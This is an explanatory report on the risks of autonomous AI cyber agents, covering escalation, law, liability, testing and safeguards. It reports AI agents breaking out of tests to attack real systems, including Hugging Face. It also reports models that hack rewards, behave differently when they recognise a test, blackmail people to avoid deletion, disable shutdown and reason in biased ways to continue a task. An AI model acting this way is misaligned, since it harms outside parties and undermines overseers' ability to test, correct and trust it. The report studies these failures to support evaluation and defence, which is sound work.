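Suppose two agents each respond to an attack within 20 seconds and aim to do as much damage as they have suffered. If both overestimate that damage by 25%, each response does 1.25 times as much damage as the one before. After ten responses, or 200 seconds, the damage per response has grown about ninefold, although neither agent aims to escalate. If each agent instead aimed for 60% of its estimate, each response would do 0.75 times as much damage as the last, and after ten responses the damage per response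 would have fallen to about 6% of its starting level. Faster agents would not change these multipliers, but they would leave people less time to notice whether the conflict is escalating.

Financial markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes. An exchange's software then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, which helped to end the fall, but no comparable mechanism can pause both sides in a conflict between hostile states.

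### Retaliation against a borrowed machine

An invented example shows how automatic retaliation can go wrong. Arden and Brovia are rivals, and Caldia is a neutral country.

At two in the morning, hostile traffic from a server in Caldia begins to overwhelm the control centre of Arden's electricity grid. Arden has given its defending agent permission to disable any machine that attacks the grid. Fifteen seconds after the attack begins, the agent disables the server. The traffic stops, and the agent reports success.

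The server belongs to a Caldian hospital, which uses it to send test results to the wards. Hackers working for Brovia had broken into it a week earlier. They now switch to another of the several hundred machines they have hijacked in the same way and resume the attack. Meanwhile, Caldia's investigators trace the intruder in the hospital to Arden's military network. They have no evidence that Brovia was involved, so it appears to them that Arden has attacked a hospital in a country at peace.

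The agent correctly identified the machine sending the traffic but wrongly treated it as the enemy. More accurate tracing would only have made it more confident in that mistake. The real attacker lost almost nothing. If Brovia had hijacked 500 machines, and one in 50 was as important as the hospital's server, disabling them all would have caused about ten such emergencies, possibly in several countries.

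Arden's agent could instead have blocked the server's traffic at the edge of Arden's network, which would have ended that part of the attack just as quickly without interfering with any system in Caldia. Retaliation is easier to justify when blocking is impossible or when the server is controlling the rest of the attack, but the agent would still have to identify who else depends on the server.

State hackers sometimes use one another's machines. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them to spy on other countries. An autonomous agent that retaliated against the apparent source might have attacked Iran for a Russian operation.

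### What war games have found

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, mostly by asking them to play national leaders. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each governed an imaginary country for 14 turns. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the results. The team tested five models in three situations: a calm start, an invasion of one country by another, and a cyberattack by one country on another.

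All five models escalated, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. No model reduced tension to a statistically significant degree in any of the three situations. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. All five models are now obsolete.

Newer models plan better but do not seem more peaceful. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models tried to predict each other's moves and sometimes announced one intention while acting on another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind designed for use on a battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly,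 although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

The results depend heavily on how researchers design the game. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when Payne's games had no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when they had a deadline. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated an earlier war game with two changes that needed no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially throughout the game. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because changes that reduce escalation in a game may not do so in an unfamiliar crisis.

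Comparisons of language models with people also give mixed results. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play teams of American officials in a fictional crisis with China, then gave language models the same decisions. The models and the experts agreed on many points, but the models could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a game that addresses the problem of speed more directly. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Because the finding comes from a single game, it shows that such a crisis is plausible but not how often one would occur.

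None of these games can establish how likely a real war is. They begin with a crisis because a game in which nothing happens would teach their designers little. A model loses nothing if an imaginary city is destroyed, and it may be imitating the many novels and strategy books in which crises end badly. A real leader can also call an ally, wait a week or think of an option that is not on the list. The decisions differ too, since a defending agent chooses which computer to disconnect, not whether to invade a neighbour. The games can help show which conditions make a model more aggressive, such as Payne's deadlines, which an agent defending a network under attack would also face.

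### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

The strongest reason to doubt these scenarios is that no cyberattack is known to have started a war, although states have spied on and sabotaged one another's computers for decades. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and became public in 2010, but Iran did not respond with military force. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 after blaming it for a cyberattack that disrupted Albanian government services.

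Cyber operations may even help leaders avoid violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military systems instead. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) found a similar attitude among the American public. In its survey experiments, people were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the damage was the same.

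This record is good evidence that not every stray agent would start a war, but it mostly shows human restraint. Leaders had time to doubt who was responsible, consider what they might lose and decide to do very little. Automatic retaliation would remove some of those decisions. It might still do little harm if people kept control of every response beyond the network, but in March 2026 the White House promised in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm."

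Agents are especially dangerous in systems that nuclear and conventional forces share. In *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) points out that satellites and communications systems can serve both. For instance, the American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also help defend against conventionally armed missiles. If an agent entered such a system to collect information about a local war, the victim could not easily tell whether it was there to spy, to interfere with conventional forces, or to disable the country's early warning before a nuclear strike. A country that feared a nuclear strike might feel pressure to use its own nuclear weapons before losing control of them.

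Some evidence suggests that people would resist this pressure. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game with 580 players in which some teams learned that their nuclear command systems might be vulnerable to hacking. This did not lead them to strike first with nuclear weapons. Overconfidence was a greater danger, as teams that believed they could hack the enemy's nuclear command fought more aggressively. Vulnerability also encouraged some players to automate their nuclear forces or delegate control of them in advance, so fear of cyberattacks could lead a state to remove people from the decision to use nuclear weapons.

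In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not mention agents that enter the warning and communication systems that the decision depends on.

### The law on striking back

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. Most governments that have published a view accept that a cyber operation can amount to force if it does the sort of damage a bomb would do, such as wrecking a power station or killing people. They agree less about operations that only delete data or cost money.

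A state may use force in self-defence if it suffers an armed attack. In a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. The United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. Under either view, the response must be necessary and proportionate, and the defender has to show who attacked it. In 2003 the court rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran partly because the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile that hit a tanker.

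Most hostile cyber operations do too little damage to qualify as armed attacks, but they can still be illegal. France and many other states hold that breaking into computers on another state's territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain does not recognise sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace. A state that has suffered an illegal act may take countermeasures, which are responses short of force that would normally be illegal. They must be proportionate, aimed only at the state responsible, and reversible as far as possible. The victim should usually ask that state to stop first, unless the matter is urgent.

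These rules give Arden very little protection. Caldia did not attack it, so Arden cannot claim self-defence or countermeasures against Caldia. A state can sometimes justify harming an innocent country by pleading necessity, but only if it faced a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and had no other way to prevent it, and Arden could have blocked the traffic. Arden might argue instead that Caldia failed in its duty not to let others use its territory for illegal acts, but that duty applies to acts a state knows about, and Caldia did not know its territory was being used this way.

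During an armed conflict, humanitarian law also applies. It bans targeting civilians (the principle of distinction) and disproportionate attacks, and it requires the parties to take precautions to avoid harming civilians. Even if an enemy misuses a hospital to launch attacks, the hospital normally loses its protection only after a warning and a reasonable time to comply. An agent that responds in 15 seconds does not allow enough time for either.

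A planned operation can be illegal too, but its planners have more opportunity to get the facts right:

| Legal question | Planned operation | Automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Analysts can compare intelligence from several sources, sometimes for months. | The agent mainly knows which machine sent the traffic. |
| Is a response necessary? | Officials can first ask for help or issue a warning. | The answer depends on a rule written before the attack. |
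| Who would suffer? | Planners can study the target and ask a lawyer. | The agent may have seconds to find out what else the machine does. |
| Have the facts changed? | A commander can cancel the operation. | The agent has to notice the change and stop itself. |

International law does not prohibit a response merely because it is automatic. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles without a separate human decision for each shot. These guns fire at the missile without trying to find whoever launched it. Blocking hostile traffic is similar and rarely raises a legal problem. Retaliation, by contrast, depends on a judgment about who is responsible, which is the part of the decision an agent is least equipped to make quickly.

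### American policy on agents that attack

The US Department of Defense has a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, but the January 2023 version excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review many new autonomous weapons. The laws of war still bind anyone who uses an autonomous cyber agent, but the directive's requirements for design, testing and review do not apply.

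This exclusion could change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September, but there seems to be no public report of a new version by early December, so it is unclear whether the exclusion will survive. A new version would not necessarily be stricter. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a separate order for a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

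The US administration wants to use more AI agents and carry out more cyberattacks. Its March cyber strategy commits it to using agents for both defence and disruption, and promises to stop adversaries before they break into American networks. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this emphasis on striking first a major departure from earlier strategies. The strategy is only a few pages long and sets no limits on what an agent may do without approval.

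The strategy also promises to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. On 12 August, Infosecurity Magazine reported, Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme to do this. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the government can authorise American companies to spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and to disrupt or destroy their systems. Every operation needs review and written approval from the programme's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

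Despite these serious limits, the definition of a target creates a risk of escalation. The programme targets groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials must assume that a group qualifies unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Many criminal groups have partial or hidden ties to a state. A company could therefore attack a group that another government regards as its own, even though no one in Washington had decided to confront that government.

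The memorandum also requires a company to stop and report if an operation exceeds its approved limits. Its examples all involve accidentally targeting Americans or systems in the United States. The requirement probably covers a mistake in a third country, such as the one involving Caldia's hospital, but the drafters evidently had Americans mainly in mind. Companies may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they forfeit if they break their contract, but that is small compared with the damage a badly aimed operation could do.

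The public text neither mentions AI nor excludes it. According to a Just Security article, the administration is probably open to using agents in the programme. The article notes that the Pentagon agreed in May to use models from eight AI companies on classified systems. Even if every operation needed written approval, a director might approve only an agent's objective and a list of targets, and the agent might then choose its own route between them. The article recommends that senior officials certify an AI system before it is used in the programme and tell congressional committees about their decisions. This would at least identify the people who judged the system fit to use.

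Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies able to operate on a large scale will accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* also finds that the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether the programme works.

### Who answers when nobody gave the order?

Under international law, states are responsible for what their armed forces and officials do, even when those people exceed their orders. Most lawyers treat an agent as a tool of whoever deploys it, so a government could not escape responsibility by showing that its military agent had acted outside its authorised scope. The American government would also be responsible for the operations of companies in its new programme, because the memorandum places those operations under its "supervision" and control.

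A private company's accident is different because the company's home state is not automatically responsible for its conduct, although the state might be if it knew of continuing intrusions and did nothing. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November with three other nonprofit organisations, lists several intrusions by AI companies' agents, including one into an Australian government healthcare database. The BBC had reported that this agent belonged to OpenAI, an American company. Australia is a close US ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but the same intrusion into a Chinese or Russian ministry would be much harder to explain.

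Individuals are harder to hold responsible. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who sent an agent against a military target may not have intended or known that it would disable a hospital. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but software cannot commit a crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for some acts of an autonomous weapon. His argument is persuasive when a failure was unforeseeable, but less so when an operator ignored warnings or allowed an agent to retaliate against machines it could not identify, because the decision to deploy the agent was itself careless.

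When a purchased agent causes harm, the operator may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the operator used it badly. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said responsibility for harm from AI failures was often unclear, which gave companies too little reason to spend money on security. They added that liability had improved safety in areas where it was clear. In the United States, military contractors have a further defence under a 1988 Supreme Court decision. They are usually immune from claims over a design if they built the equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers they knew about. Probably no one can specify a language model's behaviour precisely enough for its supplier to qualify.

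A California lawsuit is testing how far a developer has to answer for its agents. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, so it cannot blame a separate developer or operator. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew that its models could be destructive and deceptive and still tested them without adequate barriers or monitoring. He does not argue that OpenAI ordered the attack. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions.

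The suit relies on two older areas of law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that the tests endanger any computer connected to the internet. Neither claim requires the state to prove what an agent intended. This approach is sensible because the company's decisions left a record that a court can examine with familiar methods.

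According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference would support the claim that OpenAI misled the public, but the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, so some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

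Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted individual misleading statements. Counting that way cost Johnson & Johnson $302 million in an earlier case about the marketing of pelvic implants. The court orders may matter more than the money, because the court could use them to dictate how OpenAI tests its agents.

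OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company also complained that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This argument does not help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because if every laboratory knew that agents could behave this way, OpenAI should have known it too. It may be a good argument for regulating the whole industry, and the nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI.

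No court has yet ruled on the claims, and even a victory for California would do little to help the victims of a military agent. States are generally immune from lawsuits in one another's courts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction. A hospital like Caldia's would probably depend on its own government to demand compensation and on Arden to agree to pay.

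## How can such a system be analysed before people rely on it?

Lawsuits and compensation come after the damage, so an operator who wants to prevent harm has to analyse an agent before relying on it. The analysis should begin before any testing, because a test is only useful once somebody has decided what it should look for.

### Five steps for a hospital agent

Suppose a hospital plans to let an agent guard its network at night. The agent can disconnect computers, lock staff accounts and block traffic. The hospital could analyse it in this order:

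1. State whose interests count and what must never happen. Patients come first, including those of a small clinic that shares the network. The hospital decides that the agent must never disconnect equipment that is treating a patient, change a medical record or touch a computer that belongs to somebody else. Writing this down early makes it harder to explain away a bad test result later.
2. List the agent's permissions and everything it can reach. The hospital discovers that the agent's credentials also open the laboratory's system, which it has no need to enter, and that locking a nurse's account also locks the nurse out of the drug cabinet.
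3. Trace how each harm could come about, working backwards from the harm to its possible causes.
4. Test the agent against those causes.
5. Decide who may accept the remaining risk. The security team wants intruders gone and the vendor wants a sale, so neither should decide alone. The medical director answers for the patients and should be able to refuse. Any approval should lapse when the agent, its permissions or the network changes.

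For the third step, the hospital can borrow from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework for investigating accidents. It sorts causes into system-related factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as prompt injection) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). The table applies these categories to the worst harm on the hospital's list.

| Kind of cause | How the agent might disconnect a patient's equipment | What to test |
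|---|---|---|
| System-related | Its training penalised missed intruders but took no account of treatment. | Does it spare equipment in use when an intruder may have reached it? |
| Contextual | An intruder plants a false message in a log. | Do planted messages change its actions? |
| Cognitive | It mistakes a burst of medical scans for stolen data. | Does it recognise unusual but legitimate traffic? |

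A protective measure can also weaken the system it protects. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018) therefore advises comparing the system with and without the measure before introducing it, and including the adversary in the analysis. The hospital could replay last year's incidents with and without the agent, then have a specialist play an intruder who knows how the agent reacts. An intruder who learned that the agent locks accounts at the first suspicion might trick it into locking out the night staff.

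### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures whether an agent can do something, such as find an intruder, while a tendency test measures what it does when it has a choice. Researchers usually call these tendencies propensities, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour.

An agent can pass one kind of test and fail the other. The hospital's agent might find every intruder in a capability test but disconnect a ward whenever it cannot remove an intruder quickly. A weaker agent might stay on its assigned network only because it does not know how to leave. The hospital could infer little from that record about how the agent would behave after an upgrade.

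Many tendencies cause trouble when an agent has either too much or too little of them, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives each test item a lower and an upper limit. One such tendency is risk aversion. With too little of it, the hospital's agent would cut off patients, and with too much, it would fail to stop an intruder from copying their records.

Developers can test a system's tendency to do something forbidden separately from its skill by making the act easy. Anthropic built an imitation of the attack on Hugging Face in which every step was deliberately simple. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to hack its rewards did so in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 presumably had enough skill too, so the two models probably differed in tendency.

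Tendencies also vary with the situation. In another of Anthropic's tests, a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the agent's scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. On ordinary software tasks inside a closed environment, Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to get out, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs. A hospital that saw only the software results would think Mythos 5.1 much safer than the hacking exercise suggests.

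Harm also requires an opportunity, so the list of permissions matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the means, motive and opportunity of agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of a single model at its release.

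### Measuring how well a network recovers

A hospital also needs to know how well its network withstands an attack and recovers with the agent in place. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) reviewed the available methods and found weaknesses in all of them. Experts can estimate risks, but they tend to be overconfident. Simulations are safe, but they include only known threats and dependencies. Exercises in which specialists attack a real system are more realistic, but they are usually too expensive to run more than once, which doesn't provide enough data for statistics. They also focus on whether the attackers get in and neglect how the system recovers.

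Ligo and colleagues discuss a measure that covers recovery too. Plot how well the system functions over time, and take the area under the curve. Suppose an attack hits the hospital, and two agents respond differently over the next ten hours:

- Agent A disconnects half of the hospital's systems for two hours, after which everything works. The area is 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 1 = 9, or 90% of the maximum.
- Agent B disconnects a fifth of the systems for eight hours. The area is 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 = 8.4, or 84%.

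A defensive agent that disconnects a hospital's intensive care unit does worse than one that disconnects only billing and staff training, even if it looks better on a measure that ignores what the machines are for. Ligo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how well the system accomplishes its mission. In one military simulation they describe, an attack cut the systems' performance by 50% without significantly affecting the mission. For a hospital, the measure might be how many patients got their treatment on time. This is harder to measure, because somebody has to know which treatments depend on which machines. Software that infers such dependencies from network traffic gave promising results for a power grid, but researchers considered it unreliable in the military study.

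The area also depends on the strength of the attack, so an agent that faced a weak attacker gets a misleadingly good score. Ligo and colleagues suggest plotting functioning against the attacker's effort, but they leave open how to score a period without an attack.

Average performance can be high despite a disastrous failure. If every system in the hospital failed for ten minutes, the average over ten hours would fall by less than 2%, but a patient could die. The hospital should therefore count violations of its absolute prohibitions separately.

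### What ten thousand clean trials prove

Suppose the hospital runs n trials and the agent never does anything harmful. If the agent had a probability p of causing harm in each trial, and the trials were independent, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

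| Clean trials | Upper bound on the harmful rate | Harmful acts this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If the hospital's agent takes 200 protective actions a day, or 73,000 a year, then 10,000 clean trials do not rule out about 22 harmful actions a year, though the true number may be far lower or zero. The medical director would have to decide whether the hospital can accept that risk, which depends on whether a harmful action means a locked billing account or a disconnected ventilator.

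A single harmful act raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer retrains the agent to fix the problem, the hospital should start counting again from zero, because the retrained agent is a different one.

### When the bound does not hold

The calculation assumes that no trial affects another, which fails when agents can communicate. Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of ten groups of 1,000 agents, and one misbehaving agent would draw in the rest of its group. The hospital has observed only ten independent cases, and the upper bound on the chance that a group goes wrong is about 26%. The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, but it is too rough for such small numbers. OpenAI's agents influenced one another in this way. One that had judged its task unsolvable set up the July message board, and Wijk and colleagues report that more than 50 others were posting there within a few hours.

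The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent's tendencies depend on the other agents it meets. When these are unknown and keep changing, test results go out of date, and the operator has to judge the agent more by what it can do. Conditions in a hospital are a little easier to predict, but they still change when it buys new scanners, switches suppliers or has a busy winter.

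Trials can also miss failures that occur only under rare conditions. If an agent misbehaves only when a backdoor's trigger is present, a million trials without the trigger will not reveal the misbehaviour. An intruder can also look for the conditions in which the agent fails and then create them every time.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better or worse than usual as a result. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes research in which Gemini models recognised a test for a particular kind of misconduct and deliberately engaged in that misconduct. Tests can therefore overstate or understate how badly a model would behave in real use, and more trials of the same kind will not correct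 the error.

Testers look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, which may not stay readable. At a US Senate hearing in September, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not clearly interpret. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months" and said that one OpenAI model's reasoning in 2025 had not been entirely in English or fully understandable.

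### When the test itself is the danger

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Four Claude models also entered real outside systems during hacking exercises that Anthropic ran between January and July 2026. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database. Anthropic had no warning from its earlier audits of misconduct this severe.

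Impossible tasks are one hazard, as in OpenAI's test, so testers should check that a task can be solved before they start. They may still want to give an agent an impossible task to see whether it stops and reports failure. Anthropic has added such tasks to its tests, but in simulated environments, where a bad choice harms nobody.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, ran its exercises without the safeguards that customers get. The barrier around such a test is nearly all that protects outsiders, so somebody should check it independently before the agent starts. The tested system also differs from the one the hospital will use. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely. The hospital therefore needs results for the complete system as well as for the model without safeguards.

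A score that counts only successes can hide harmful actions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents that had to follow a policy on safe actions. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. In the hospital's test, an agent that removed an intruder by disconnecting intensive care would get full marks. Evaluators could catch this by reading the record of the agent's actions or by failing any run that broke one of the hospital's prohibitions.

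Companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

### Finding an agent's motive after an incident

Some failures will get past any analysis. When one does, investigators need to know whether it was a mistake, where the agent did not realise it was causing harm, or misalignment, where it knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains that the remedy depends on the cause. Requiring approval for deletions may be enough if an agent deleted something out of confusion, but an agent that did it deliberately may find a way around the requirement.

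A bad action alone does not settle the question. The same article reviews ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In 86% of trials in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a line from the prompt that told the model to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals. In another case, models that disabled their own shutdown mechanism were confused about which of two instructions took priority, and they stopped disabling it once somebody clarified this.

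Analysts can test a suspected motive by working out what else it predicts and checking whether that happens. Researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, a small programming job that it could finish properly only by fixing a large number of old errors. It took a forbidden shortcut in 13% of attempts. The researchers suspected laziness, so they tested whether it took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. To check whether it was hiding anything, they then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It never favoured the narrower review after cheating, so they found no substantial evidence that it was, although the model may have recognised the test.

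Anthropic used similar methods on its own incidents. Throughout its attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the attack separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The original had clearly made that judgement after only 1 in 100 of its actions. The researchers then replayed a moment just before the model committed itself to the attack and added signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11% without the added signs, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop the original plan.

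Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but interpreted nearly all of it in whatever way let the task continue, so these results do not fit neatly into either category. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and could not find a single cause for it in the model's training.

In one of the experiments, Anthropic reminded the model of the permitted scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that stays within its limits in a five-minute test may not do so at the end of a long night, so some of the hospital's tests should last as long as a shift.

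All these methods have limits. A model's written reasoning may leave things out, and its answers to later questions depend on how those questions are worded. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity can produce false explanations. Replays start in the middle of an attack, so the model may merely be continuing what it was already doing.

Replays also require good records. Investigators need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also lists documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. A hospital has to arrange for all this before it switches the agent on.

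### The case for independent investigators

A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents and have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the two groups of questions METR would ask.

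The first group of questions concerns the misconduct. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second group concerns causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

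To answer these questions, investigators would need enough access to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

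Anthropic's experience is a good argument for the proposal. In July, the company described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, apparently because Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic also missed the January incident when it searched its records in July. It found the overlooked transcripts itself in August, but only because it was collecting material for an outside review by METR.

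Outsiders can do little without good terms of access. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, whereas Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. METR would be an obvious choice for such work, so it has an interest in its own proposal. It also still depends on companies to grant it access.

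Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should be present during development, because a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound on this point because an unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the attack.

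A hospital has none of this access. It can test how an agent behaves on the hospital's network, but to learn what the training rewarded, it has to rely on the developer or on outsiders the developer has given access.

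## Which safeguards reduce the danger?

A hospital can use tests to estimate how often its agent might do harm, but it needs safeguards to reduce the danger. It can restrict, monitor and switch off its own agent. It doesn't control an intruder's agent, so it has to make its network harder to attack and rely partly on outsiders, such as the companies that rent computing power to the intruder.

### Narrow permissions and isolation

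The easiest safeguard is to give an agent only the access its task requires, which security specialists call least privilege. The hospital in the earlier example discovered that its agent's credentials also opened the laboratory's system. Removing that access prevents the agent from causing accidents in the laboratory, whatever its motives. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* also recommends dividing a network into segments, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the next.

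The attack on Hugging Face allows a rough comparison between narrow and broad credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent obtained a credential that covered a single server, and Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for much broader access. Other agents found more powerful credentials and reached administrator level. OpenAI had made a similar mistake by letting many research workloads share one credential. It has since removed that credential from new workloads.

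Narrow permissions cannot prevent an agent from misusing access it needs. An agent that has to disconnect computers can disconnect the wrong one. A hospital could limit the damage by letting the agent disconnect only a few computers an hour, and none in intensive care.

Isolation puts a barrier between an agent and the outside world, which makes it most useful during tests. Barriers usually have openings, because agents need software and data to do their work. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach internal services that did. The company now puts high-risk code behind two separate layers of network isolation and forbids it even indirect internet access. It is also developing tools that use its own models to search for gaps.

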